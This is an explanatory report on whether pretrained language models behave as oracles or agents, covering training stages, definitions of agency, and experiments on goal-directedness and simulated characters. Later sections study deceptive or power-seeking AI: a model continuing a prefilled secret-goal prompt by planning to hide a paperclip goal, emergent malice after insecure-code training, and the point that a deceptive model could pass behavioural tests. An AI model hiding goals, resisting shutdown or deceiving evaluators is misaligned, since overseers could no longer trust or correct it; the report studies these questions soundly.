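# Are large language models oracles or agents? Planning, memory and the agency of pretrained models

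## How language models are trained and run, and how the question arose

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Most people know these models as systems that answer questions, so they look like what writers on AI risk call oracles, AI systems that only answer questions and take no other action. The same models now also write and run software, search the web and work through long tasks, which makes them look like agents, systems that choose actions over several steps to bring about some outcome. Companies build both kinds of product from the same pretrained network, which raises the question of whether that network is an oracle or an agent before anyone has trained it to chat or to act. The answer matters for safety because a system that already has some of the properties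 of an agent may need only a small change to become one.

### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model narrowly as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or part of one. English tokens match words fairly closely because English makes up so much of the training text. German words tend to be split into more tokens, and the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

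Their running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". Given this text, the network assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, with almost nothing for "of" or "wasn't". One such run of the network, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. An ordinary program outside the network then picks a token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. This step is called sampling. If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the end of the phrase and runs the network again on the longer text. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The program repeats these steps until the reply ends. The chance of getting "all the" from this start is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%, so two replies to the same prompt will often differ within a couple of words.

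The loop turns the model's output into its input. Once "all" is in the text, the network conditions on it just as it does on the words a person typed. The network's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout. A later pass can use information from earlier passes only if it is in the text or can be computed from it, and the text has a maximum length, called the context window.

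Pretraining uses the same forward pass on text that already exists. At each position the network gives its probabilities for the next token, and the training program computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the text goes on with "all", a *p* of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 (in natural logarithms), and a *p* of 0.77 would give 0.26. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

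Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. A player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, hears the correct word whether or not the guess was right, and then guesses the word after that. In pretraining, too, a bad guess raises the loss but the passage continues as written, so the network's outputs never change what it sees next. They do that only once somebody runs the sampling loop. This is a fair reason to call the pretrained model only a predictor, but it doesn't settle much, because we can know how the network learned without knowing what it learned.

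A network trained to predict the next word learns many facts. Predicting the word after "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and finishing a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote it. The network also learns to answer questions this way, without anyone having to build that ability in. If the input is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by "A:", "Charles" becomes a very probable next word, then "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by answers.

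### The stages of training

Developers continue training models after pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes each stage of training for six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in more detail than most companies give. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters. In pretraining, it learned to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens.

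The team then midtrained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens. The objective was still next-token prediction, but the team chose the data more carefully and lengthened the context window in steps from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The data were weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. They also included trajectories, which are full records of an agent attempting a task, including its thoughts, its actions and the responses it received.

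The objective changes in post-training. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward, to train five specialist versions of the midtrained model. The specialists covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while withholding answers they could not support. Each acted in an environment such as a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer). A verifier scored the outcome, and training reinforced the behaviour that succeeded. The team then merged the five into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is again next-token prediction, but on demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted.

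Midtraining is the newest of these stages and the least settled. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes specialised data such as code, mathematics and instructions with general text.

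Midtraining makes this report's question harder to test. If a model acts competently after midtraining, the cause could be the trajectories it read at that stage, so the result would be weak evidence of what a network learns from ordinary human writing. Pretraining data are also less purely human than they were. The K2 Team's include roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, text that other models generated or rewrote, and one of the released datasets consists of reasoning, planning, games and rewritten documents. Experiments on pretrained models from 2020 and 2026 therefore provide rather different evidence, and it is worth checking which model an experiment used.

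### Continuing a document and replying to a person

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or to earn reward. It continues documents. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the company's base model of 2020. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 continued with four more requests: to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. The output is useless as a reply but quite reasonable as a continuation, because the original request could well have come from a list of similar ones.

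The same network will give a reply if the document calls for one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to lay out the text as a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", put the request in the user's turn, and let the model continue the Assistant's. In 2021, a research group placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the request, which made further help the most likely continuation. The model was still continuing a document, as it did in pretraining. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compare such a model to an author and the Assistant to one of its characters. They also include a story by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. The model has him write a lukewarm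 one. To continue the story sensibly, it had to keep track of what each character wanted and knew.

Post-training makes a model reply to prompts by default. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat models, by having people write demonstrations of good answers and rank several of the model's outputs. It trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 so that its outputs scored highly with the reward model. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

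OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It reasoned that the new training, which used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, had little room to teach anything new. This is an early version of an argument that recurs throughout the debate. The inference was sensible in 2022, but it depends on post-training being small. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter companion to the paper by Marks and colleagues, says that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025 and will probably keep growing.

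A base model answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation of the text. Otherwise it may produce more questions, a story, or both sides of an argument. Much of what makes a chatbot look like an oracle comes from the transcript format and from post-training.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The question of whether language models are oracles or agents took its present form in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. On 14 November 2023, Bouchard (2023) asked the forum's readers *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, dismissed the excitement about neural networks in 2008, but by 2023 he was warning that they might soon outstrip humanity. The answers dealt mostly with dates and with how opaque neural networks are.

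Then one commenter, here called the questioner, remarked that language models had turned out more human-like and more oracle-like than people had expected, but that this might change once developers used reinforcement learning to add planning. Another commenter, the sceptic, disagreed sharply, writing that the models were nothing like oracles precisely because they had turned out human-like. The sceptic argued that even the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which looks like a transparent procedure, is a form of agentic behaviour in which the model uses its own text as hints.

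The sceptic pictured an oracle that looks facts up in a database and manipulates logical symbols in plain view, and credited the expectation to Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. The source is very probably a conversation held on 27 October 2013 at MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works. In the transcript, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, describes almost exactly this machine. It turns an English question into a logical and probabilistic form, consults a large relational database and returns an answer. Steinhardt said that Amodei thought such a system plausible, while Yudkowsky thought that any system able to understand English as people do would also be able to reason well enough to have goals. In MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreement, Steinhardt and Amodei considered an oracle-like system relatively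 plausible, while Yudkowsky considered it really hard.

The disagreement narrowed during the conversation. Yudkowsky allowed that an oracle without goals might be possible, but only after some fifty years of work beyond what a safe AI with goals would take, and Amodei concluded that they disagreed only about time and difficulty. Amodei also raised the possibility of a system that neither "oracle" nor "agent" describes well, one that runs a very agent-like process inside but at the top level does little more than print an answer on a screen. Yudkowsky said that having goals at the low level and none at the high level made no sense to him.

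The sceptic is right that a language model is unlike Steinhardt's machine, since it has no table of facts to consult and no chain of logical steps that an engineer can read off. But the questioner explained in the next comment that they were using "oracle" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in his book *Superintelligence*, to mean an AI that answers questions and does not act. The questioner added that pretrained models did not seem very agent-like because they were confined to answering questions, though this was changing fast as researchers gave them tools. GPT-3's list of requests shows that this description fits chat models better than base models. The broader point still holds, because a network that only continues text takes no action in the world either.

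The questioner then tried to combine the two views. If the sceptic was right, the models seemed to have plenty of agentic capability and to lack only the memory and planning to use it. Asking for agentic behaviour properly, or applying standard reinforcement learning (RL) methods, might then easily produce a good deal of it. The questioner asked whether the models' properties and dangers would change once RL made them into proper agents that did more than chat for a few turns.

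This was the questioner's inference. The sceptic had said that the models' written reasoning was agentic, but not that anything was holding it back. The inference is still worth taking seriously, because it turns a dispute about a word into something experiments can test. It contains three claims, and each could be false independently of the others. For example, a model might have the ability but lack something other than memory, or RL might produce good agents by teaching them new skills.

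1. The agency is there after pretraining. A base model already has some ability to pursue goals over several steps, though it doesn't show this in ordinary question answering.
2. Weak planning and missing memory are what hold it back.
3. Tools and reinforcement learning release the ability, and do not create it.

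## What counts as an oracle, a tool or an agent

The questioner's first claim was that a base model already has some agency, and nobody can test that without a definition of agency. The many definitions in the literature conflict even on simple machines such as thermostats. Much of the conflict arises because some definitions concern what a system can affect, some what its behaviour achieves, and others what happens inside it.

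### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts powerful AI systems into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system that is not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already used this definition of an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012).

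"Oracle", "genie" and "sovereign" are grand names for categories that include ordinary systems. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle, and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that an AI with an office job and no plans to take over the world would be a sovereign. A coding assistant that takes a request, works on it for an hour and waits for the next one is a genie.

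Bostrom's castes differ more in how people would control them than in what they could ultimately do, because each could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle that can answer any question could drive a car if someone repeatedly asked it which way to turn the steering wheel and connected its answers to the car. An oracle could also be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that people have confined to answering questions.

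Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to keep goals out of an AI. In an old reply that the reading-group guide reprints, he argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to find out and pick one answer from an enormous number of possible ones. A person who says "7:30" when someone asks the time doesn't notice having a goal, but they wanted to answer, and they looked at a watch they had bought for that purpose. This argument applies less well to a language model than to the machine Yudkowsky had in mind, because a model in pretraining doesn't choose what to learn and is trained on whatever text the training program feeds it. The argument applies better to a model that writes out its reasoning, which has to choose what to work out next.

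### Tool AI

The idea of a tool AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces it to a 2011 discussion with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky set it out more fully in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The package as a whole isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick the user into taking a particular road.

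Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, including the likely results of A and the other actions that scored well, while the agent executes A. Programmers can build the tool whenever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all existing software. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with their scores and left the choice to a person.

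He distinguished tools from oracles. In his reading, the Singularity Institute's writers pictured an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, or as an agent with a carefully designed wish to be helpful. His tool had no wishes and did not need to be confined. Later writers often dropped this distinction. Steve, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, treated tools as a kind of oracle and contrasted oracles with agents, because an agent might also send emails or control machinery. A commenter asked whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would stop being an oracle if it could phone for an ambulance as well as report the weather. Steve replied that it would definitely be an agent, and that an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection at all.

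Steve has since disowned parts of the post, but many people use the words this way. Oddly, this means a chatbot becomes an agent when its maker connects it to a phone line, even though its neural network hasn't changed. The definition is useful for deciding what to connect a model to, but not for finding out whether the model had any agency before it was connected.

Karnofsky's scheme fits language models only in part. A forward pass assigns probabilities to tokens and an ordinary program acts on them, so calculation and execution are about as separate as he wanted. But the probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, rather than how well an action would turn out, which is what Karnofsky's scores measured. So when a chatbot recommends a plan, the program has no list of rejected plans and their expected results to show the user.

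His tool was supposed to do nothing by itself, have no goals and be open to inspection. A system can have one of these properties without the others, though people have tended to assume that they go together. For example, a payroll program that looks up salaries in a table and pays them is transparent but still acts, while the workings of a chatbot without tools are opaque even though it only answers. The sceptic and the questioner on LessWrong could therefore both be right, because the sceptic used "oracle" to mean a transparent store of facts and the questioner used it to mean a system that only answers. Only the questioner's meaning contrasts with "agent", since a transparent system can still act.

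### Tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we often predict a system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and would act on them, an approach he called the intentional stance. Most people playing against a chess computer predict its next move by asking which move would be good, without knowing anything about its circuits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises the view as holding that there is roughly no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only say how well that description fits its behaviour. The description fits a thermostat a little. We can say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but this tells us hardly anything more than "it switches on below 20".

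Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its observed behaviour *b*:

P(agent | *b*) = P(*b* | agent) P(agent) / [P(*b* | agent) P(agent) + P(*b* | device) P(device)]

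Suppose an object on a grid moves four squares to the right. A device that picks one of four directions at random for each move would do this with a probability of (1/4)⁴, or about 0.004. Suppose the agent description, which has to cover many possible destinations, gives the same moves a probability of 0.04. If we started out thinking the two equally likely, we should now be 91% confident that the object is an agent. But if we add devices that always move right to our list of possible devices, and give them half of the weight we had put on random ones, the same moves make the probability of an agent only about 7%.

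The test is hard to apply to language models because nobody has a good list of the devices that a network with billions of parameters might be. Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tried the test only in small grid worlds.

Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2023), proposed a test that doesn't need such a list. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If somebody rewired a house so that turning on the heating made it colder, a person would work this out and turn the heating off. An ordinary thermostat would keep turning it on as the house got colder, so it fails the test, even though keeping the house warm had looked like its goal.

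The test distinguishes habits from purposes well, but it leaves unclear how the system may adapt and how long it has to do so. A language model's parameters are fixed while it runs, so in that sense it learns nothing from the rewired heating. But if its input mentions the rewiring, it may well suggest switching the heating off next. Further training could also change what it does. The result therefore depends on whether "the system" means the network, the network together with its text, or the whole process that trains it.

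All these tests allow for borderline cases. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) instead proposes a threshold. Some things must be "up to" an agent, in the way that a cat can choose whether to push a glass off the table while a Mars rover can't choose whether to explore. An agent's actions and goals must also always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the surroundings themselves, and its actions must change these factors in turn. The paper concludes that the language models of the time were not yet agents, although some designs built around such models suggested how agency could be achieved.

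Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil care about the threshold because we trust agents and give them responsibilities, while we merely rely on machines. The threshold seems reasonable for questions of trust, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a program well below it can still delete someone's files.

### Goal-directedness and ability

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or it may be able to and not make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

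GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*c − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the average score from choosing actions at random, and *R*c is the best average score possible with the model's abilities. A GD of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks involved stacking imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Suppose a model has four blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can out of two. Two random blocks give 15 cm on average and the best two give 17 cm. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of around 10%. As a made-up example, suppose the model measures accurately enough to build 16.8 cm towers when measuring is its only job, but the towers it actually builds are 16.2 cm. Its GD is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.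 Everitt and colleagues estimated *R*c in a similar way, by testing each model on the separate parts of a task and simulating 10,000 attempts that combined the results.

Building the tall tower was the information-gathering task. In a second task, the researchers told the model the heights and asked it to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers. At each step, there was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The last task combined the others, so the model had to measure, plan and build. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds per task.

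Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but it then built a tower without taking them, and the tower was not the best one. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when told what to build, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build.

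When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its performance rose but stayed well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a property of the model rather than of a particular task.

These results count a little against the questioner's assumption that weak planning and missing memory held language models back. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach a task, although on three of the four tasks they needed a reminder in the prompt that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time, in a single text at least as long as in the full task. These models generally did better this way than when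 they did the whole task themselves, so the length of the text doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The models stopped measuring too early even though they knew what to do.

This is not strong evidence. All eight models had been through post-training, which may have taught them to be brief, and brevity conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The experiment included no base models, and it left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. It ran in March and April 2025, so the rankings are no guide to the agents of late 2026.

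### Evidence from inside a network

Good behaviour can also mislead, since a system might behave well for reasons unrelated to the goal we gave it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined a model's internal activations as well as its actions. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI, text maps of 300 mazes and asked it to reach a goal square in each, one move at a time. It attempted each maze ten times. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls.

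On the smallest mazes 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, and on the largest 78.7%. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. If so, habits learned from the training text interfered with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

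Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from the network's activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could identify what was on a given square of the maze about 70% of the time. It placed the model's own position and the goal within two squares of their true locations on average. Errors in the map recovered by the probe may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on that map. Some of those matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good.

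They trained other probes to predict the model's coming moves. The best of these got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for uniform guessing. That baseline is rather easy to beat, since paths through a maze often continue in a straight line, but the researchers made the probe predict all the moves at once so that it couldn't base later guesses on earlier ones.

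Probes can read the map from the model's activations, but it is unknown whether the model uses the map in that form to choose its moves. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the activations with ones from an altered maze, in which the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the maze or the token just before the action. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, had no effect.

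### Interface, function and internals

These definitions and experiments concern three questions that people often treat as one. Steve's definition is about the interface, meaning whether the system can act on anything besides a reader. Kenton and Everitt mostly address function, which is whether the system's behaviour serves a goal and keeps serving it when circumstances change. Arghal and colleagues use probes to study internals, meaning whether the system represents goals and plans.

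| System | Interface: can it act? | Function: does its behaviour serve a goal? | Internals: does it represent goals and plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, it switches the heating | Yes, until someone rewires the heating | A set temperature, but no plan |
| Chess engine | Only by choosing moves in a game | Yes, very strongly, within chess | Yes, it scores positions and searches sequences of moves |
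| Base model | No, it returns probabilities for the next token | It continues text, and any further goal varies with the document | Disputed |
| Chatbot without tools | Only through what its readers do | Often, towards the user's request | Some evidence, with its use of them uncertain |
| Coding agent | Yes, it edits files and runs commands | Often, towards the task in its prompt | As for the chatbot, and it may also write plans down |

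Planning and acting are separate abilities. A thermostat acts without a plan, while a chess engine plans extremely well but can't affect anything outside the game. The chatbot and the coding agent can be the same network, distinguished by the scaffold, which is the ordinary program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Moving from one to the other therefore needn't change anything in the last column.

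The questioner's first claim is about function and internals, and the base model is hard to classify by either. In the story about the job reference, the network wrote a letter that served the jealous colleague's ambition well. But the ambition was the character's, and in the next document the same network might just as easily write for someone who wanted the opposite.

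## Whether predicting human text produces an agent

The case for the questioner's first claim, that a base model has latent agency, starts from the model's ability to write as a jealous colleague in one document and as his rival in the next. A network that can do this has learned something about how people pursue their aims. People write to get things done, so a large collection of text records agents at work. To predict that text well, a network has to infer what each writer wants. It is therefore an imitation learner, a system that learns to act by copying others. When run, it infers from its input what the task is and who is writing, and continues as that person would.

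There is good evidence that networks infer what writers want, but it is much less clear that a network that has learned to imitate millions of agents is itself an agent.

### Inferring what the writer believes and wants

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the argument a precise form. A writer has beliefs *B* and desires *D*, forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and produces a text *U*. The training data contain only the texts, so a language model learns an approximation of

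P(*U*) = Σ P(*U* | *I*) P(*I* | *B*, *D*) P(*B*, *D*)

where the sum runs over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that writers might have. The network never observes these, but keeping track of them is a good way to predict the text. Suppose a document claims that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the best evidence for it. Hardly anybody believes this, so the network can't rely on having seen the sentence finished. It has to predict what else a person who did believe it would say.

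Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its writers asserted facts from set A, a third asserted facts from a different set, B, and a third asserted anything from either set, including contradictions. Each article had one writer and ten statements, with nothing to identify the writer. After training on 10,000 articles, a small network generated new ones, of which 31% fitted an A writer, 33% fitted a B writer, and 36% fitted only a writer who mixed the two. A simple classifier applied to the network's activations partway through an article identified the kind of writer 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state on A articles, 89% of the articles it generated were A-type and the rest were mixed. The network had therefore inferred the kind of writer, and this inference controlled the text it generated next.

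The experiment also makes it hard to call the network an agent. The network writes that A is true in one article and that B is true in the next, so as a whole it has no view of the facts. Andreas concludes that it clearly isn't an agent with intentions of its own, although people can easily make it act like one of the writers.

In a larger 2017 experiment, which Andreas also discusses, Radford and colleagues found something similar in real text. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value alone predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

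Andreas's examples of longer stories are weaker evidence about pretraining because they came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. In one of them, Syd eats Lou's lunch from the office freezer and hides the theft by refilling the box from a vending machine, which takes some grasp of what Lou will notice. But the model also made odd mistakes, such as having one narrator say that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them when they were a child.

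Andreas acknowledges that some text has no purpose behind it. A network that predicts server logs and rainfall tables learns about the world, but not about anyone's aims.

### Amortised Bayesian meta-reinforcement learning

Some people on LessWrong who think language models already have a lot of agency describe them as doing amortised Bayesian meta-reinforcement learning. A simple betting game illustrates most of the idea.

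A machine holds one of two coins. One lands heads 70% of the time and the other lands tails 70% of the time. A player bets on each flip and earns a point for being right, which makes this a reinforcement learning problem. A *Bayesian* player starts out thinking the two coins equally likely and updates after every flip. After heads, heads, tails, the probability that the machine holds the heads coin is

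(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.7

so the player should bet on heads.

If we train a network on thousands of these games, choosing the coin afresh each time, no fixed bet does well in all of them, so the network has to learn how to work out the coin during the game. This is the *meta* part, since the network learns a way of learning. It can do this without applying Bayes' rule after every flip, because only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Three heads and two tails, for example, also give a probability of 0.7. The network can therefore keep a running difference and bet on whichever side is ahead. Training does the hard work in advance, and the network reuses the result in every later game.

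On this picture, every document is a new game, and the hidden coin stands for facts such as who is writing, for whom and why. The network's parameters stay fixed while it reads, but its activations come to reflect a better guess about those facts. That would explain how a base model can see three English words with their French translations and then translate a fourth without further training. Much of the direct evidence that networks learn such shortcuts comes from small networks trained on artificial problems, such as fitting straight lines to points, and people disagree about how far it applies to large language models.

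"Reinforcement learning" is the least fitting part of the phrase. The player in the coin game earns points, but pretraining does not reward a network for how the events in its training text turn out. The usual reply is that the network learns from the experience of other agents, who did have something to gain. This reasonably explains where its skills come from, since a network that predicts the moves of strong chess players well can play strong chess. But the same training also rewards it for predicting a beginner's blunders, so it has no general tendency to win.

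### Simulators and characters

The main rival view is that the network is a simulator and that any agents are characters it produces. People who hold this view often compare the network to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a person climbing a hill and a rock rolling down it. Similarly, the network can continue a story about a villain without sharing the villain's goals. The plan may succeed, or fail because of the villain's vanity, depending on how such stories tend to go.

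Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a version of this view in a 2023 paper on role play. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) summarises the view as saying that the network at any moment is simulating a weighted mixture of all the characters who fit the text so far. Each new token makes some of them less likely. Andreas similarly observes that the network starts without a commitment to any particular beliefs and gradually acquires the writer's beliefs as the program samples tokens. Unlike a person, who usually has an opinion before writing it down, a sampled character may get one from a random draw.

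Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list several things a pretrained model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator of many different people, an agent that tries to minimise its own loss, and an agent that seeks power and hides it. They think the best description is probably a predictive model of the world. They compare the model to a system that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events get written about and the writing ends up in a training set. A prompt gives the system part of what the camera recorded, and the system predicts the rest.

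They doubt that a model could predict text well by representing only the writer. What people write depends on their surroundings, so predicting a stock trader's emails requires some idea of what the market is doing. They expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and the rest of the world more roughly.

Hubinger and colleagues also endorse the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own abilities. If this is right, better prediction lets the network portray more agents, including more capable ones, without making the network itself pursue any particular goal more effectively.

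Pretraining doesn't reward a network for making text easier to predict, because the network's outputs never change the text it has to predict. An agent whose goal was to predict well would want to do this. Given the chance to write a story, it might repeat one word forever, since every later prediction would then be correct. This difference is a reason to doubt that the network is such an agent. Hubinger and colleagues call a predictor *myopic* if it makes each prediction as good as possible without trying to make later ones easier. They argue that myopia is relatively simple for training to produce, though they don't treat it as guaranteed.

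### Looking for an agent behind the character

Hubinger and colleagues propose a list of "markers of agentic behavior" for testing whether a model is a predictor or an agent. Researchers would ask the model what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money, and whether it would like to control a robot. They would also tell it that an unhelpful answer now would let it be much more helpful later, and see whether it gives the unhelpful answer. The model should have had no training on such questions beyond pretraining, because developers can train a model to give almost any answer.

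A pure predictor would show many of the same markers. Most people want money and would object to somebody switching them off, so a model that predicts people will write similar answers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people the same questions. If a model seemed much more agentic than the people did, that would be some evidence that it wasn't merely predicting a human, although it might still be predicting an unusually determined character.

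Marks and colleagues give an example of how misleading a marker can be. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, and planned how to avoid the subject. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, so the network more likely produced it as the most familiar way to continue a text about an AI with a secret goal.

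One of the proposed tests is better at distinguishing the two views, because each implies a different result. The researchers tell the model that they will try to carry out whatever it predicts, and ask which experiment they will run next and how it will turn out. Then they ask again, saying this time that they will ignore the answer. An agent that cares about accuracy should choose a dull experiment with an obvious result the first time, because that prediction is easy to make come true, whereas a myopic predictor has no reason to prefer dull experiments. A goal that kept appearing in unrelated documents would also be evidence of an agent. If the model's recipes, ghost stories and legal letters all slightly favoured keeping the network running, their different writers could hardly explain it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a deceptive model might pass any of these tests, because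 they only measure behaviour.

Research on further training gives the character view some support. A model trained to write insecure code may also start to express a wish to harm people in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write such code, so the training makes malice more probable in general. Their explanation also correctly predicts that the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice.

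Another experiment showed that training a model on descriptions of a character can be enough to change how it behaves in that role. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

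These results show that characters explain a lot, but not that they explain everything. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims for it. In the other, the network is a "masked shoggoth", named after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and plays the Assistant for purposes of its own. They are unsure how close current models are to either. A commenter on their post raised a third possibility, that reinforcement learning on a scale comparable to pretraining gradually distorts the character rather than simply selecting a different one.

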